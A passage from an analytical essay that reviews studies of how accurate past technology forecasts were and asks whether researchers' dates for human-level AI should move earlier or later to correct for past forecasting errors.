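| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 18 developments over 30 years | Happened or failed to happen, as predicted | 72% |

Most of the gap between 14% and 76% probably comes from different scoring rules. Fye and Mullins counted a forecast as "close" if its error was within 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. Kott and Perconti checked only whether a technology existed by 2020, and they accepted a tested prototype in any country. Under their rule, the 2016 forecast that AI would match the best Putnam entrants by 2051 would count as a success, although the predicted date was decades too late.

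Kott and Perconti's figure overstates the forecasters' accuracy in other ways. They turned statements that something was "possible" into statements that it would happen, which discards the information a calibration test needs. They also didn't count important technologies that nobody had predicted. Their list includes both a forecast that aircraft would carry lasers able to destroy other aircraft and a forecast that laser weapons would not be available, so one of the two was almost certain to get some credit.

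The choice of documents also affects the measured success rate. Fye and Mullins used the same 30% margin but found success rates of 14% and 37% for long-range technology forecasts. Albright's predictions came from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Mullins checked 32 forecasts from the same book, on a mixture of subjects, and only 12 succeeded. Muehlhauser (2016) also examined the book's technology forecasts in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*.

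Mullins found that 48% of forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded, compared with 16% of those based on expert opinion. Nearly all of the expert forecasts came from a single RAND report of 1964, and the numerical ones included United Nations projections of population, which is much easier to extrapolate than the arrival of a new kind of machine. The gap is therefore limited evidence for preferring calculations like Cotra's to surveys of researchers. Fye drew the more modest conclusion that experts did best at predicting whether something would happen and numerical methods at predicting when.

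Mullins allowed a larger margin of error for more distant forecasts. A ten-year forecast could miss by three years and still count as a success, while a thirty-year forecast could miss by nine. The reported success rates, 34% for forecasts ten years ahead, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% for more than twenty, therefore don't show that distant forecasts came as close as near ones. By the same standard, the 2023 median for HLMI will succeed if HLMI arrives at any time between about 2040 and 2054.

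Mullins also reports that every method beat an uninformed guess. Open Philanthropy was not convinced by the random guesses used for that comparison, and a better comparison would be hard to build for events this varied. None of these studies gives a success rate that can be applied directly to human-level AI. Kott and Perconti found the same contrast as Albright, with accuracy of 87% for technologies that gather or process information and 65% for those with physical effects. Fye also found computing and robotics forecasts more accurate, but neither Fye nor Kott and Perconti could explain the difference.

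### Should today's dates move earlier to correct for past errors?

Past forecasting errors support opposite corrections to researchers' dates for human-level AI. AI has recently passed several milestones long before researchers expected, which might suggest that they are biased towards late dates and that their dates for human-level AI should be earlier. But the failed predictions of the 1960s were too early, which suggests moving the dates later.

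A crude version of the proposal is easy to test. It divides the time an event took by the time an old forecast had predicted, then multiplies the 2023 survey's 24-year wait for HLMI by the result.

| Past forecast | Expected wait | Actual wait | "Corrected" median for HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a Millennium Prize problem (2023) | 27 years | 3 years | Mid-2026 |
| Match the best Putnam entrants (2016) | 35 years | 9 years | About 2030 |
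| Outrun the fastest people over 5 km (2016) | 10 years | 10 years | 2047 |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee (2016) | 5 years | More than 10 years | After 2071 |
| Do any work a person can do (Simon, 1960) | 20 years | More than 66 years | After 2102 |

The corrected dates range from this year to the next century, depending on which past forecast is used to make the correction. The correction based on the Millennium problem gives a median date that has already passed without HLMI. Using all 32 tasks from the 2016 survey, rather than a few striking ones, would give almost no correction, because AI had achieved about as many of them by 2023 as the forecasts implied.

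A second problem is that the last task to be automated determines the date of HLMI. Solving a Millennium problem early doesn't bring HLMI much closer if robots can't wire a new house until about 2040, the date researchers forecast in 2023.

A good reply is that an AI that excels at mathematics and programming may speed up AI research, including research on robots, and so bring the slow tasks forward too. The AI Futures Project's dates depend on this effect. But this argument is about how AI progress works, and it would hold even if past forecasters had been unbiased. Supporting it requires evidence about how much AI speeds up research, which a list of old forecasting errors can't provide.

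The failed early dates are no better a guide, since most of the computer scientists in Michie's 1972 poll were far more cautious. Those failures are a reason to distrust confident short-timeline forecasts from a few enthusiasts, but they don't justify adding decades to the median of a survey of thousands of researchers.

Other fields offer no standard correction either. Both Fye and Mullins found that forecasters were as likely to expect events too early as too late. But forecasts may have been too early more often than these results suggest. If the predicted date has passed and the event still hasn't happened, the forecast was too early, but the size of its error can't yet be measured. Leaving such forecasts out makes forecasters look less optimistic than they were.

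Correcting forecasts for past errors makes most sense when the same kind of forecaster has made the same kind of error many times on similar questions. Forecasts of AI benchmark scores come close to this, because forecasters in several tournaments and panels set them too low between 2021 and 2026. There is therefore a fair case for raising the typical forecast for next year's mathematics or programming tests. The case for moving an HLMI date is much weaker and depends on when the forecaster chose it. A date unchanged since 2016 leaves out a lot of later evidence, but a forecaster who has already moved from 2060 to 2040 because of the benchmark surprises would count the same evidence twice by moving the date again for that reason.
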